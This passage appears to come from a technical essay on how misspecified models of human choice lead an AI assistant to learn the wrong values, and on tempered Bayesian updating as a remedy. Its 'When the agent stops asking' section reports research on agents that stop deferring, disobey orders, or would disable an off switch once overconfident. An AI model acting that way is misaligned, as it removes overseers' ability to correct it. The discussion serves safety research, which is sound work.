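Suppose the assistant uses the noisily rational model and assumes that people pick what they value 90% of the time. Sweets then have a probability of 0.1 under Health and 0.9 under Treats, and fruit has the reverse. Each order of sweets multiplies the odds of Treats to Health by nine, and each order of fruit divides them by nine. The user orders sweets 60% of the time, so the log odds against Health change on average by

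0.6 × ln 9 − 0.4 × ln 9 = 0.44 per choice

If both hypotheses start at 0.5, the average log odds give Health a weight below one in a thousand after about 16 choices. Each choice multiplies or divides the actual odds by nine, so the weight first falls that low when orders of sweets outnumber orders of fruit by four, which takes 20 choices on average.

The user's real rate of 60% is closer to the 90% that Treats predicts than to the 10% that Health predicts, with relative entropies of 0.31 and 0.75. Bayes' rule therefore correctly finds the hypothesis that predicts best, but that hypothesis assigns the user the wrong values.

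Lowering the threshold makes the outcome worse. The table shows what happens if the assistant deletes the first hypothesis to fall below the threshold. The last column gives the limit from Ville's inequality for an agent whose model of human choice is correct.

| Deletion threshold | Chance of deleting Health | Average choices until a deletion | Chance of deleting a true hypothesis, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
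| 0.001 | 84% | 13 | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 94% | 31 | 0.0002% |
| One in a billion | 98% | 48 | 0.0000002% |

With a high threshold, the assistant occasionally deletes Treats by luck because the user starts by choosing fruit several times in a row. A lower threshold gives the misleading evidence more time to accumulate.

Setting Health aside instead of deleting it doesn't help much here. After 100 choices, the odds against Health are typically about 12 quintillion to one and still growing. If the user then changed habits and ordered fruit 60% of the time, it would take about another 100 choices for Health to return to even odds.

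Assuming a less reliable user only slows the process. If the assistant thought people pick what they value 60% of the time, the log odds against Health would grow by 0.08 per choice on average and reach the same level after about 85 choices. Any assumed rate above one half eventually leads the assistant to Treats, and at exactly one half it learns nothing.

### Errors that the models tolerate

Inferring what someone wants from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about human choice still let an agent with unlimited data learn the right rewards. For the noisily rational model, the answer depends on what the agent needs to learn:

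- To find out which plans are best, it is enough that the person picks the truly best action more often than any other, and picks every action sometimes.
- To rank all plans correctly, including the bad ones, the person must really be noisily rational. Only the value of β may be wrong.

The user who orders sweets 60% of the time fails the first condition. A user who ordered them 40% of the time would meet it, and the assistant would eventually settle on Health even though it wrongly assumes a rate of 90%.

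This result assumes unlimited data, however, and an agent that deletes hypotheses may discard the right one before it has seen enough. For the user who orders sweets 40% of the time, an assistant with a threshold of 0.001 still deletes Health first in 16% of cases, about 80 times the limit that would apply if its model were correct.

The model of perfect rationality tolerates no errors. The standard models also don't tolerate a mistake about how the person's actions affect the world, or about the discount rate, which is how much less the person cares about later rewards. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a slightly wrong discount rate would usually lead to slightly wrong rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from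 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all plans identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned rewards can be at least 0.5 from the true ones, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

Large rewards can cancel out at one discount rate and not at another. Suppose that entering a room gives a reward of 1,000 and leaving it a step later gives a penalty of 1,010.1. Someone who discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step is indifferent to the detour, because 0.99 × 1,010.1 is about 1,000, so their behaviour can't reveal whether these rewards exist. At a factor of 0.98, the same detour is worth about 10, which would outweigh an ordinary preference worth 1. An agent that assumes the wrong discount rate can learn rewards that leave a large remainder like this.

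Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. At β = 2.2, someone who values fruit 0.01 more than sweets picks fruit 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, arbitrarily small errors in behaviour can produce almost the largest possible error in the rewards. This is true even among reward functions of the same overall size.

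These are worst cases over every possible reward function, and an assistant that considers four candidates doesn't face most of them. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the list of candidates may avoid some of the failures, provided the true rewards stay on it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites some encouraging experiments from a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

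### Options the person did not have

We can infer a person's values from a choice only by comparing it with what they could have chosen instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

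If the household assistant made this mistake with its assumed rate of 90%, every purchase would multiply the odds of the wrong conclusion by nine, even though the shopper always bought the best pack they knew about. After four shopping trips, the odds would have grown by a factor of 6,561.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in simulations. A simulated person had a limited set of routes across a grid that contained lava and a goal, and demonstrated the best one. A robot then inferred the person's rewards from that route, but assumed the person had chosen from a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

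| Routes the robot thought the person had | Could the person take the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The median was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

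In one example from that last group, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared this route with others that were all shorter and crossed less lava. It concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, when the person actually wanted short walks that avoided it.

Designers will never know exactly which options a person had, so they have to choose whether to assume too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest too many, since that makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend too few. Their example is a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't help spilling most of it. If the robot assumes this person could have kept the cup upright, it infers that they want to spill coffee.

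They prove that, when a person is perfectly rational, assuming the person had too many options can reduce the probability of the true rewards to zero, while assuming too few can at worst teach the robot nothing. The best of all the actions available to the person is also the best of any smaller set that includes it, so leaving out options never makes it look like a mistake under the true rewards. But if the robot includes options the person never had, one of them may be better, which would make the person's action look like a mistake.

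Jonnavittula and Losey then tested this with ten students, who used a simple joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks they couldn't demonstrate properly. One robot assumed the students could have made any movement. Another compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as a version with fewer joystick commands. The second robot's estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the students preferred it.

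Robots that assumed too many options became overconfident in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations but tended to be underconfident in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. The results probably depend on how the researchers chose the options. For an agent that deletes hypotheses, learning nothing is much less harmful than deleting the true one, which is a reason to assume too few options rather than too many. However, the proof covers only perfectly rational people.

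### Pushing a robot arm

Robots that learn from people pushing them can make a similar mistake. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. The robot has hypotheses about how far the cup should be from the table, but none about how far it should be from people. The push also happens to move the arm a little nearer the table. The robot interprets pushes as attempts to correct something it has hypotheses about, so it learns to carry the cup lower.

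The researchers first recorded 12 people pushing the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these recordings. They then calculated what it would have learned if it had known about only some of these features. Even when people were trying to change a feature the robot didn't know about, their pushes altered the known features enough to cause significant unintended learning.

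In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no hypotheses about the fault they were correcting. One version of the robot learned from every push in full. The other learned less from a push that seemed an inefficient way to change anything it knew about. The same test can also help an agent notice that it is missing a hypothesis. When the robot knew about the fault, the two versions performed about equally well. When it didn't, the version that learned from every push in full ended up significantly further from what the participants wanted, and they reported having to undo more unwanted changes.

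These robots kept a single running estimate of what the person wanted, so later pushes could still correct it. An agent that had deleted the hypothesis "the cup should stay high" after misreading a few pushes could not recover this way.

The failure may also be hard to detect. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that a robot can mistake a value missing from its hypotheses for slight noise in the person's behaviour. Each demonstration may fit some hypothesis fairly well, and only a large and varied collection shows that no hypothesis fits them all. By then, an agent that prunes early may have deleted several hypotheses.

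### When the agent stops asking

An agent that has become confident in the wrong values has less reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

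Suppose the assistant is about to fill the week's basket with sweets. This is worth 1 under Treats and −5 under Health, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can ask first, and it believes that the user gives the right answer 90% of the time. With a weight of h on Health, its options are worth

acting without asking: (1 − h) × 1 − h × 5 = 1 − 6h

asking first: (1 − h) × 0.9 − h × 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 − 1.4h

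When Health has a weight of 0.1, acting is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.76, so the assistant asks. It stops asking once the weight falls below about 0.022. With this user, that happens when orders of sweets outnumber orders of fruit by two, which takes ten choices on average. That is roughly halfway to the point where a threshold of 0.001 would delete Health.

If Health still has some weight, the user can recover by objecting. By the assistant's own model, a refusal is nine times as likely under Health as under Treats, so two refusals bring odds of 81 to 1 against Health back to even. But the user now has to object unprompted. If the assistant has deleted Health, objecting doesn't help, because the assistant is certain that the user wants sweets and treats every refusal as one of the user's occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this position waits for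 the human's decision only if it believes the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by acting at once, even if it has to disable its off switch first.

For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive a formula for how much it gains by waiting:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of its belief. The number s measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's real value, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's first choice. As the robot becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the negative term remains.

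An agent should sometimes defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also show that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The assistant's confidence is a problem because it came from a wrong model.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem, in which a robot infers what a human wants from a series of orders and may disobey if it estimates that another action would be better. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that the human might care about, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. If its list of features was complete, disobeying gave the human better results, because the human sometimes gave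 bad orders.

When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Unnecessary features made the robot more obedient, and it still learned the right values eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few, which conflicts with the computational reasons for pruning.

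A wrong assumption about the human's rationality also matters less for some robots than for others. A robot that acts on the single most likely estimate of the human's values takes the same actions however noisy it assumes the human's orders are, because the assumed noise level only rescales that estimate. A robot that averages over its full posterior can be misled, because the assumed level determines how far the orders outweigh the prior.

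Carey concludes from examples like the sign error described earlier that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible. Designers might be able to verify one small module that carries out the command, but they are unlikely to get an entire prior and reward function right.

People may also be unable to say which of two outcomes they prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for this inability, whether it comes from limited powers of reasoning or from having several sets of values in mind. An agent whose hypotheses all rank every pair of outcomes would have to treat such a person's hesitation as noise.

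### Inferring values and biases together

One possible fix is for each hypothesis to cover both what the person values and how they choose. The assistant could replace Health with several versions, including one in which the user values health but gives in to temptation 60% of the time. That version gives the user's behaviour the right probabilities, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance that the assistant will discard it. Evans and colleagues, for example, built models that infer people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

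Suppose the assistant considers three combinations:

| Hypothesis | Probability of sweets | Starting weight | Typical weight after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sweets, usually picks what they value | 0.9 | 0.8 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Values health, often gives in to temptation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Values sweets, often holds back to please a partner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The assistant no longer discards the right values, and the wrong hypothesis that used to win now has almost no probability. However, the last two hypotheses give every order the same probability, so seeing more orders cannot change their relative odds. If the designer had considered temptation ten times less likely than holding back, the odds would have stayed at ten to one against Health, and a pruning rule based on weight might have removed Health.

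The user might order more fruit when the partner is away, but observing such differences does not solve the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it remains even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a process that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, someone who wants one thing and pursues it competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks what they want least.

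People find the second description absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual way to exclude absurd hypotheses, favouring simple ones, doesn't exclude it. As with the simplicity prior described earlier, a description counts as simpler if a shorter program can produce it. A program can turn "wants R, plans with P" into its opposite just by putting a minus sign in front of both, so the two descriptions are almost equally simple.

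Some useless descriptions of a person are simpler than any sensible one. In one, the person has no preferences and a planner that just produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation. A sensible account of someone who values health but weakens in the evening has to specify the values, the weakness and when it occurs. If this takes 100 more bits than the useless description, a simplicity prior gives it about 10³⁰ times less weight. Both predict the same behaviour, so further observations don't change this ratio. Of the five pruning rules, only the posterior-to-prior rule is unaffected by the difference in prior weight.

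The argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

They conclude that designers have to add what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about values or planning that observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree on when someone else is acting irrationally. One such assumption might be that what people say they want when calm is better evidence of their values than what they order when tired.

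Under that assumption, the assistant could tell the last two hypotheses in the table apart by asking the user at breakfast. If people answer such questions truthfully 90% of the time, one answer of "fruit" changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of Health. Without the assumption, the answer is just more behaviour, which the assistant could explain equally well as another attempt to please the partner.

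Joint hypotheses also make the list longer. Combining four sets of values with ten possible biases, each at ten strengths, gives 400 hypotheses instead of four, and allowing for people with several biases at once adds more. Bobu and colleagues found that updating a joint belief about a person's priorities and a single number for their rationality was already too slow for a robot arm in real time, so they used an approximation. A designer who adds biases to protect the right values therefore also gives the agent more reason to prune. Skalse and Abate also doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors.

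## Tempered posteriors: slowing the update

An agent whose model of people contains errors can let each observation count for less. It raises every likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so that

tempered odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × (likelihood ratio)^λ

Statisticians call the resulting weights a tempered posterior and often call λ the learning rate. At λ = 1 the agent follows Bayes' rule, and at λ = 0 it keeps its prior. In between, λ multiplies every change in the log odds.

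Suppose the user rescues ten objects in one afternoon because of a single sentimental mood, so the ten rescues provide no more evidence than one. An assistant that treats them as independent multiplies the odds of Keepsakes by 4¹⁰. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4, which is the correct factor. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives another case with an exact answer. If an agent assumes that its measurements have a standard deviation of σ, and the real value is s, the ideal λ is (σ ÷ s)². An agent that assumes a third of the real standard deviation therefore needs a λ of 1/9.

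### A delay for Health

Tempering does less for the user who values health but orders sweets 60% of the time. With λ = 0.25, each order of sweets multiplies the odds against Health by about 1.73 instead of nine. The weight of Health then typically falls below one in a thousand after about 63 choices instead of 16. A smaller λ would only slow this fall further, because Treats would still predict the orders better than Health does.

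If the assistant deletes hypotheses, the delay can help or harm. The table assumes equal starting weights and a deletion threshold of 0.001.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average choices until a deletion | 13 | 64 |
| Chance of deleting Health if the user orders sweets 60% of the time | 84% | 99.5% |
| Chance of deleting Health if the user orders sweets 40% of the time | 16% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the evidence favours Health in the long run, and tempering protects Health from an unlucky start. In the row above, the evidence favours Treats, and tempering removes the chance that the assistant will delete it by luck. With two equally likely hypotheses, λ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.001 have the same effect as Bayes' rule with a threshold of about one in a trillion.

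The delay is longer when neither hypothesis is closer to the truth. For a fair coin and hypotheses that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, setting λ = 0.25 raises the average time until a deletion at a threshold of 0.01 from 144 flips to 2,116. This is because the time grows with the square of the distance the log odds have to move.

### The guarantee for a true hypothesis

Tempering preserves the bound on losing a true hypothesis, provided λ is at most 1. Let R be the probability of the next observation under a rival hypothesis, divided by its probability under the true one. If the truth is on the list, R averages at most 1. The curve x^λ bends downwards when λ is below 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of R^λ is at most the average of R raised to the power λ, which is also at most 1. For example, if Keepsakes is true, R is 1/4 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability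 0.2, which averages 1. With λ = 0.25, R^λ averages 0.85.

The tempered odds against the truth are a weighted sum of such terms, one for each rival, so they do not rise in expectation and Ville's inequality applies. Tempering also strengthens the bound because, by Jensen's inequality again, the tempered odds can grow a hundredfold only if the ordinary odds would have grown by a factor of at least 100^(1/λ). With λ = 0.25, the chance of that is at most one in 100 million.

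The argument fails for λ above 1. With λ = 2, R^λ averages 3.25 in the Keepsakes example. The odds against the truth still fall four times out of five, but each object left in the bin multiplies them by 16, so their expected value rises and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Tempering also makes the agent slower to discard false hypotheses. In the earlier example where Keepsakes has 999 similar rivals and the threshold is 0.00001, setting λ = 0.25 raises the average number of objects the assistant needs to delete the rivals from 15 to 57. Until then, a cautious agent that lets any surviving hypothesis rule out an action keeps asking or refusing. An agent that weighs the benefit of asking also asks for longer. In the example with the basket of sweets, orders of sweets have to outnumber orders of fruit by seven, instead of two, before the assistant stops asking. If the user values sweets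 and picks them 90% of the time, that takes about nine choices instead of two or three.

If the likelihoods are right, lowering the threshold protects the true hypothesis and deletes its rivals sooner than tempering does. Bayes' rule with a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ also limits the risk of discarding Keepsakes to one in 100 million, and it deletes the rivals after 32 objects on average. The case for tempering therefore depends on the likelihoods being wrong.

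### Tempering only the doubtful evidence

A designer who distrusts one kind of evidence can temper only that kind. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, study such a method for combining two datasets, where one counts in full and a number between 0 and 1 determines how much the other contributes.

The assistant could do this with the user's evening orders and breakfast answers. After 100 orders, 60 of them for sweets, the odds against Health are about 12 quintillion to one under Bayes' rule. If orders count with λ = 0.25, the odds are 59,049 to one. Suppose breakfast answers count in full and people answer truthfully 90% of the time. Five independent answers in favour of fruit then bring Health back to even odds, compared with 20 under Bayes' rule. If λ applied to the answers as well, the assistant would again need 20.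 The designer still has to decide that the orders are the doubtful evidence, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### When tempering changes the destination

For most models, λ affects only how quickly the posterior settles. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, note that in regular models the posterior settles on the hypothesis nearest the truth in relative entropy for any positive power. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for much larger families of hypotheses, except when the conditions for settling fail at λ = 1 but hold at some smaller value.

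The earlier regression experiment seems to be such an exception, at least in its early stages. The best hypothesis lost weight to an average of worse ones, and that average gained most of its lead on the easy points. Raising likelihood ratios to a small power shrinks large gains more than small ones.

The coin example shows how small λ must be. With a fair coin, hypotheses of 0.42 and 0.6, and a threshold of 0.01, the agent deletes 0.42, the better hypothesis, in 37% of cases. Each head multiplies the odds against it by 1.43 and each tail multiplies them by 0.69. These average 1.06, so Ville's inequality, which requires an average of at most 1, doesn't apply. With λ = 0.25 the average is slightly above 1, and the agent deletes the better hypothesis in about 11% of cases. With λ = 0.11 the average is just below 1, so the better hypothesis has the same protection as a true one, and the agent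 deletes it at most 2% of the time. However, the agent then needs about 5,500 flips on average to delete one of the two hypotheses, up from fewer than 200.

Grünwald and van Ommen look for a λ that meets this condition for every rival of the best hypothesis. Wu and Martin explain that the tempered posterior is then also the ordinary posterior of an imaginary model in which the best hypothesis is true. So the usual guarantees apply, and an average can no longer beat the best hypothesis in the way that caused the failure.

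No positive λ does this for Health. The condition protects whichever hypothesis is nearest to the user's behaviour, and that is Treats.

### SafeBayes

The right λ depends on how the data really arise, which the agent doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

1. List some candidate values of λ. In the main regression experiment there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
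2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Imagine drawing a single hypothesis from that posterior and predicting with it. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this hypothesis gives to what happens next. Record the average loss over all possible draws.
4. Add up the losses, and choose the λ with the smallest total. In a tie, choose the largest λ.

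The third step is the important one. Ordinary Bayesian methods instead average the hypotheses' predictions before computing the loss. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 per flip, while a hypothesis drawn at random has an average loss of 0.714. Scoring the mixture would reward the agent for an average that no single hypothesis matches. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing λ by the mixture's loss, λ stayed close to 1 and the predictions didn't improve.

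On the regression data with uneven noise, SafeBayes usually chose a λ of about 0.4. It quickly found the model with the right four inputs and had far lower squared error than ordinary Bayes. It needed about twice as many observations as on data without easy points, which is reasonable because half of the observations were identical and carried little information. Increasing the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. When the assumptions about noise were correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at choosing between models. In a related experiment with one large model, it did better than ordinary Bayes even though the model was correct, because the prior favored coefficients much larger than the real ones.

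The main theorem behind SafeBayes doesn't cover the regression models, because it requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about an observation. It also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed so far, not to the latest one.

SafeBayes also takes a lot of computation. With 25 candidate values of λ and 1,000 observations, it needs 25,000 posteriors. An agent with a short list of hypotheses can store each one's total log-likelihood and recompute the weights for any λ. But it has to keep the full list while it does so, because a hypothesis that has a negligible weight at λ = 1 may be well above the pruning threshold at λ = 0.4.

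For the user who orders too many sweets, SafeBayes would make things worse. When a hypothesis is drawn at random, its average loss per order is 0.98 if it is Treats and 1.42 if it is Health. The algorithm would therefore tend to favour a λ near 1, which moves weight to Treats fastest.

### Matching information and calibrating regions

Holmes and Walker choose λ so that the agent expects to learn as much from one real observation as it would if its model were correct. If the model is correct, their λ approaches 1 as data accumulate. If the data vary more than the model predicts, λ is below 1. In one of their simulations, the model is a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, but the real counts have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. The formula gives a λ of about 0.68. Rescues that come in bursts would produce counts like these. The method requires hypotheses that vary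 smoothly, so it can't be used directly on a choice between Health and Treats.

Wu and Martin compared this method and SafeBayes with two others from 2019. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the tempered posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin resample the data many times and adjust λ until the agent's 95% regions contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples.

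The comparison measured coverage, which is how often a 95% region contains the target value. In the linear regression, the amount of noise depended on one of the inputs. The logistic regression was used to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better, and its assumed curve had the wrong shape. The table gives the results for 400 observations and the most severe errors in each model.

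| Method | Average λ, linear regression | Coverage, linear regression | Coverage, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 24% |

Syring and Martin's method did best on the linear regression, as expected, because it is designed to achieve the right coverage. All four methods failed on the logistic regression, where coverage was between 73% and 75% with 100 observations and got worse with more data. Because the model uses the wrong curve, the posterior ends up in the wrong place, and λ mainly affects its width. Wu and Martin obtained 96% coverage on this problem by replacing the likelihood with a direct count of misclassified patients and using Syring and Martin's method to set λ. Changing the model helped much more here than any choice of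 λ.

### Coarsening

All of these methods look for λ in the data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, ask the designer to say how far the data might be from what the model describes. The agent then conditions on the model having produced data close to the real data, instead of exactly the real data. If closeness means small relative entropy, this is approximately the same as tempering with

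λ = α ÷ (α + n)

where n is the number of observations and α is larger when the designer expects smaller errors. The observations together count as nα ÷ (n + α), which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair, with half the prior weight on "fair" and the rest spread over all other biases. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, the designer sets α to 1,250. If 51% of 100,000 flips are heads, Bayes' rule gives "fair" a probability below one in a million. The coarsened posterior keeps it at about 96%, however many flips follow in the same proportion. If 56% are heads, the coarsened posterior also rejects "fair".

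Coarsening with a small α is the only method here that could keep Health on the list indefinitely. Suppose α is 5, so the assistant never counts the orders as more than five choices. For the user who orders sweets 60% of the time, and so fits neither hypothesis, the odds against Health settle at about nine to one, and the chance that Health's weight ever falls below 0.001 is about 2%. The assistant stays unsure and keeps asking before it fills the basket with sweets. For a user who orders sweets 90% of the time, as Treats predicts, the odds reach about 6,561 to one, and the assistant becomes confident and stops asking.

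But the designer has to choose α well. With an α of 50, Health would typically fall below one in a billion. With a very small α, the assistant would never learn much about anyone. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that coarsened posteriors can be too uncertain when the model is better than the designer expected. Lai et al. (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that finding a suitable tolerance can require running a slow sampling algorithm dozens of times. They also note that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and fails in some simple cases.

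### Whether λ matters for prediction

Recent work suggests that with enough data λ hardly affects an agent's predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove this for cases in which the posterior settles on the best hypothesis, whether or not the model is correct. Once nearly all the weight is on that hypothesis, changing λ barely moves it. In small samples λ can matter a lot, but choosing it by how well the resulting posterior predicts left-out observations is unreliable. In their simulations with few observations, this method mostly gave a λ of zero or infinity.

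Lee and colleagues agree with Grünwald and van Ommen that an agent can't simply give λ a prior and learn it from the same data as everything else. But they argue that the agent can still find a good λ from data if it learns from a small, fixed set and tests its predictions on a growing set of held-out observations. They use this method to compute a posterior over λ.

Other results from 2026 also show how much λ depends on the method used to set it. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated regressions in which the model left out an important input. As the number of observations n rose from 100 to 5,000, the λ from SafeBayes settled at a roughly constant value, while the λ from a form of Bayesian cross-validation shrank at a rate of about 1/n. At that rate the total evidence stops growing, as it does with coarsening. They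 also prove that if λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 observations, the posterior mean no longer matches the best-fitting estimate. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a proposal to choose λ by checking whether data simulated from the posterior resemble the real data. It proves that this check can't distinguish one λ from another in the standard linear model with normal noise.

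For an agent that deletes hypotheses, λ matters even when the predictions agree. After 100 orders, both the ordinary and the tempered assistant give sweets a probability of almost exactly 0.9 for the next order. With a deletion threshold of one in a million, the ordinary assistant has typically deleted Health, while the one with λ = 0.25 still gives it a probability of about one in 59,000. Both predictions are far too high, since the user orders sweets 60% of the time. McLatchie and colleagues make the general point that tempering can't correct the predictions of a best hypothesis that is itself wrong.

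### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Researchers have often found that neural networks predict better with a λ above 1, which they call a cold posterior because the temperature is 1/λ. Here the hypotheses are settings of the network's parameters. (Some versions raise the prior to the same power as the likelihood.) *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it learns too little from the data. The regression agent had the opposite problem. One possible cause of the cold posterior effect is that people select and clean the training images, so the labels contain less noise than the model assumes. Holmes and Walker's rule also gives a λ above 1 when data vary less than expected. Another possible cause is that large networks require approximations, some of which make the predictions too uncertain.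 In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested several approximations with four kinds of prior on three sets of images, and found that the approximation affected the strength of the effect much more than the prior did. A λ above 1 may therefore be a sensible correction for such a network, but it would be dangerous for an agent that deletes hypotheses. With λ = 2 and a single rival, the upper limit on the chance that the odds against a true hypothesis ever grow a hundredfold rises from 1% to 10%.

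## Noticing that the truth is gone, and letting hypotheses return

Tempering changes how quickly an agent loses a hypothesis, but it doesn't help the agent notice the loss. The posterior weights don't help either, because they are only relative. They sum to 1 even when every hypothesis fits badly, so an agent with one hypothesis left gives it a weight of 1 whatever it observes next.

### Tests of absolute fit

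An agent can instead test whether a hypothesis fits the data at all. Suppose an agent watching a fair coin has deleted the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 0.4, leaving only 0.6. If 0.6 is right, the next 10,000 flips should include about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The agent sees about 5,000, which is 20 standard deviations too few. Even 600 flips would be enough, since the gap is typically five standard deviations by then. The agent should count only flips after the deletion, because it deleted 0.4 after seeing unusually many heads.

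An agent that repeats this test after every flip will eventually raise a false alarm. It can limit that risk to 1% by imagining a gambler, like the one who bet against Keepsakes, who bets against the surviving hypothesis, and raising the alarm only when the gambler has turned $1 into $100. If the coin is fair and the gambler divides the money as if it were, this takes about 230 flips on average. But the gambler has to guess how the hypothesis might be wrong, and one who bet as if the probability were 0.7 would lose nearly everything on the same coin.

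Statisticians more often use posterior predictive checks, which don't need a specific rival:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset as large as the real one.
3. Summarize both datasets by the same number, such as the count of heads.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the simulated number is as extreme as the real one.

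Suppose the household assistant has deleted Keepsakes, and Order, Thrift and Quiet all predict that the user rescues an old object with probability 0.2. If the user rescues eight of the next ten objects, the three weights don't change, because all three hypotheses give that result the same probability. But only about one in 13,000 datasets simulated from these hypotheses will have at least eight rescues.

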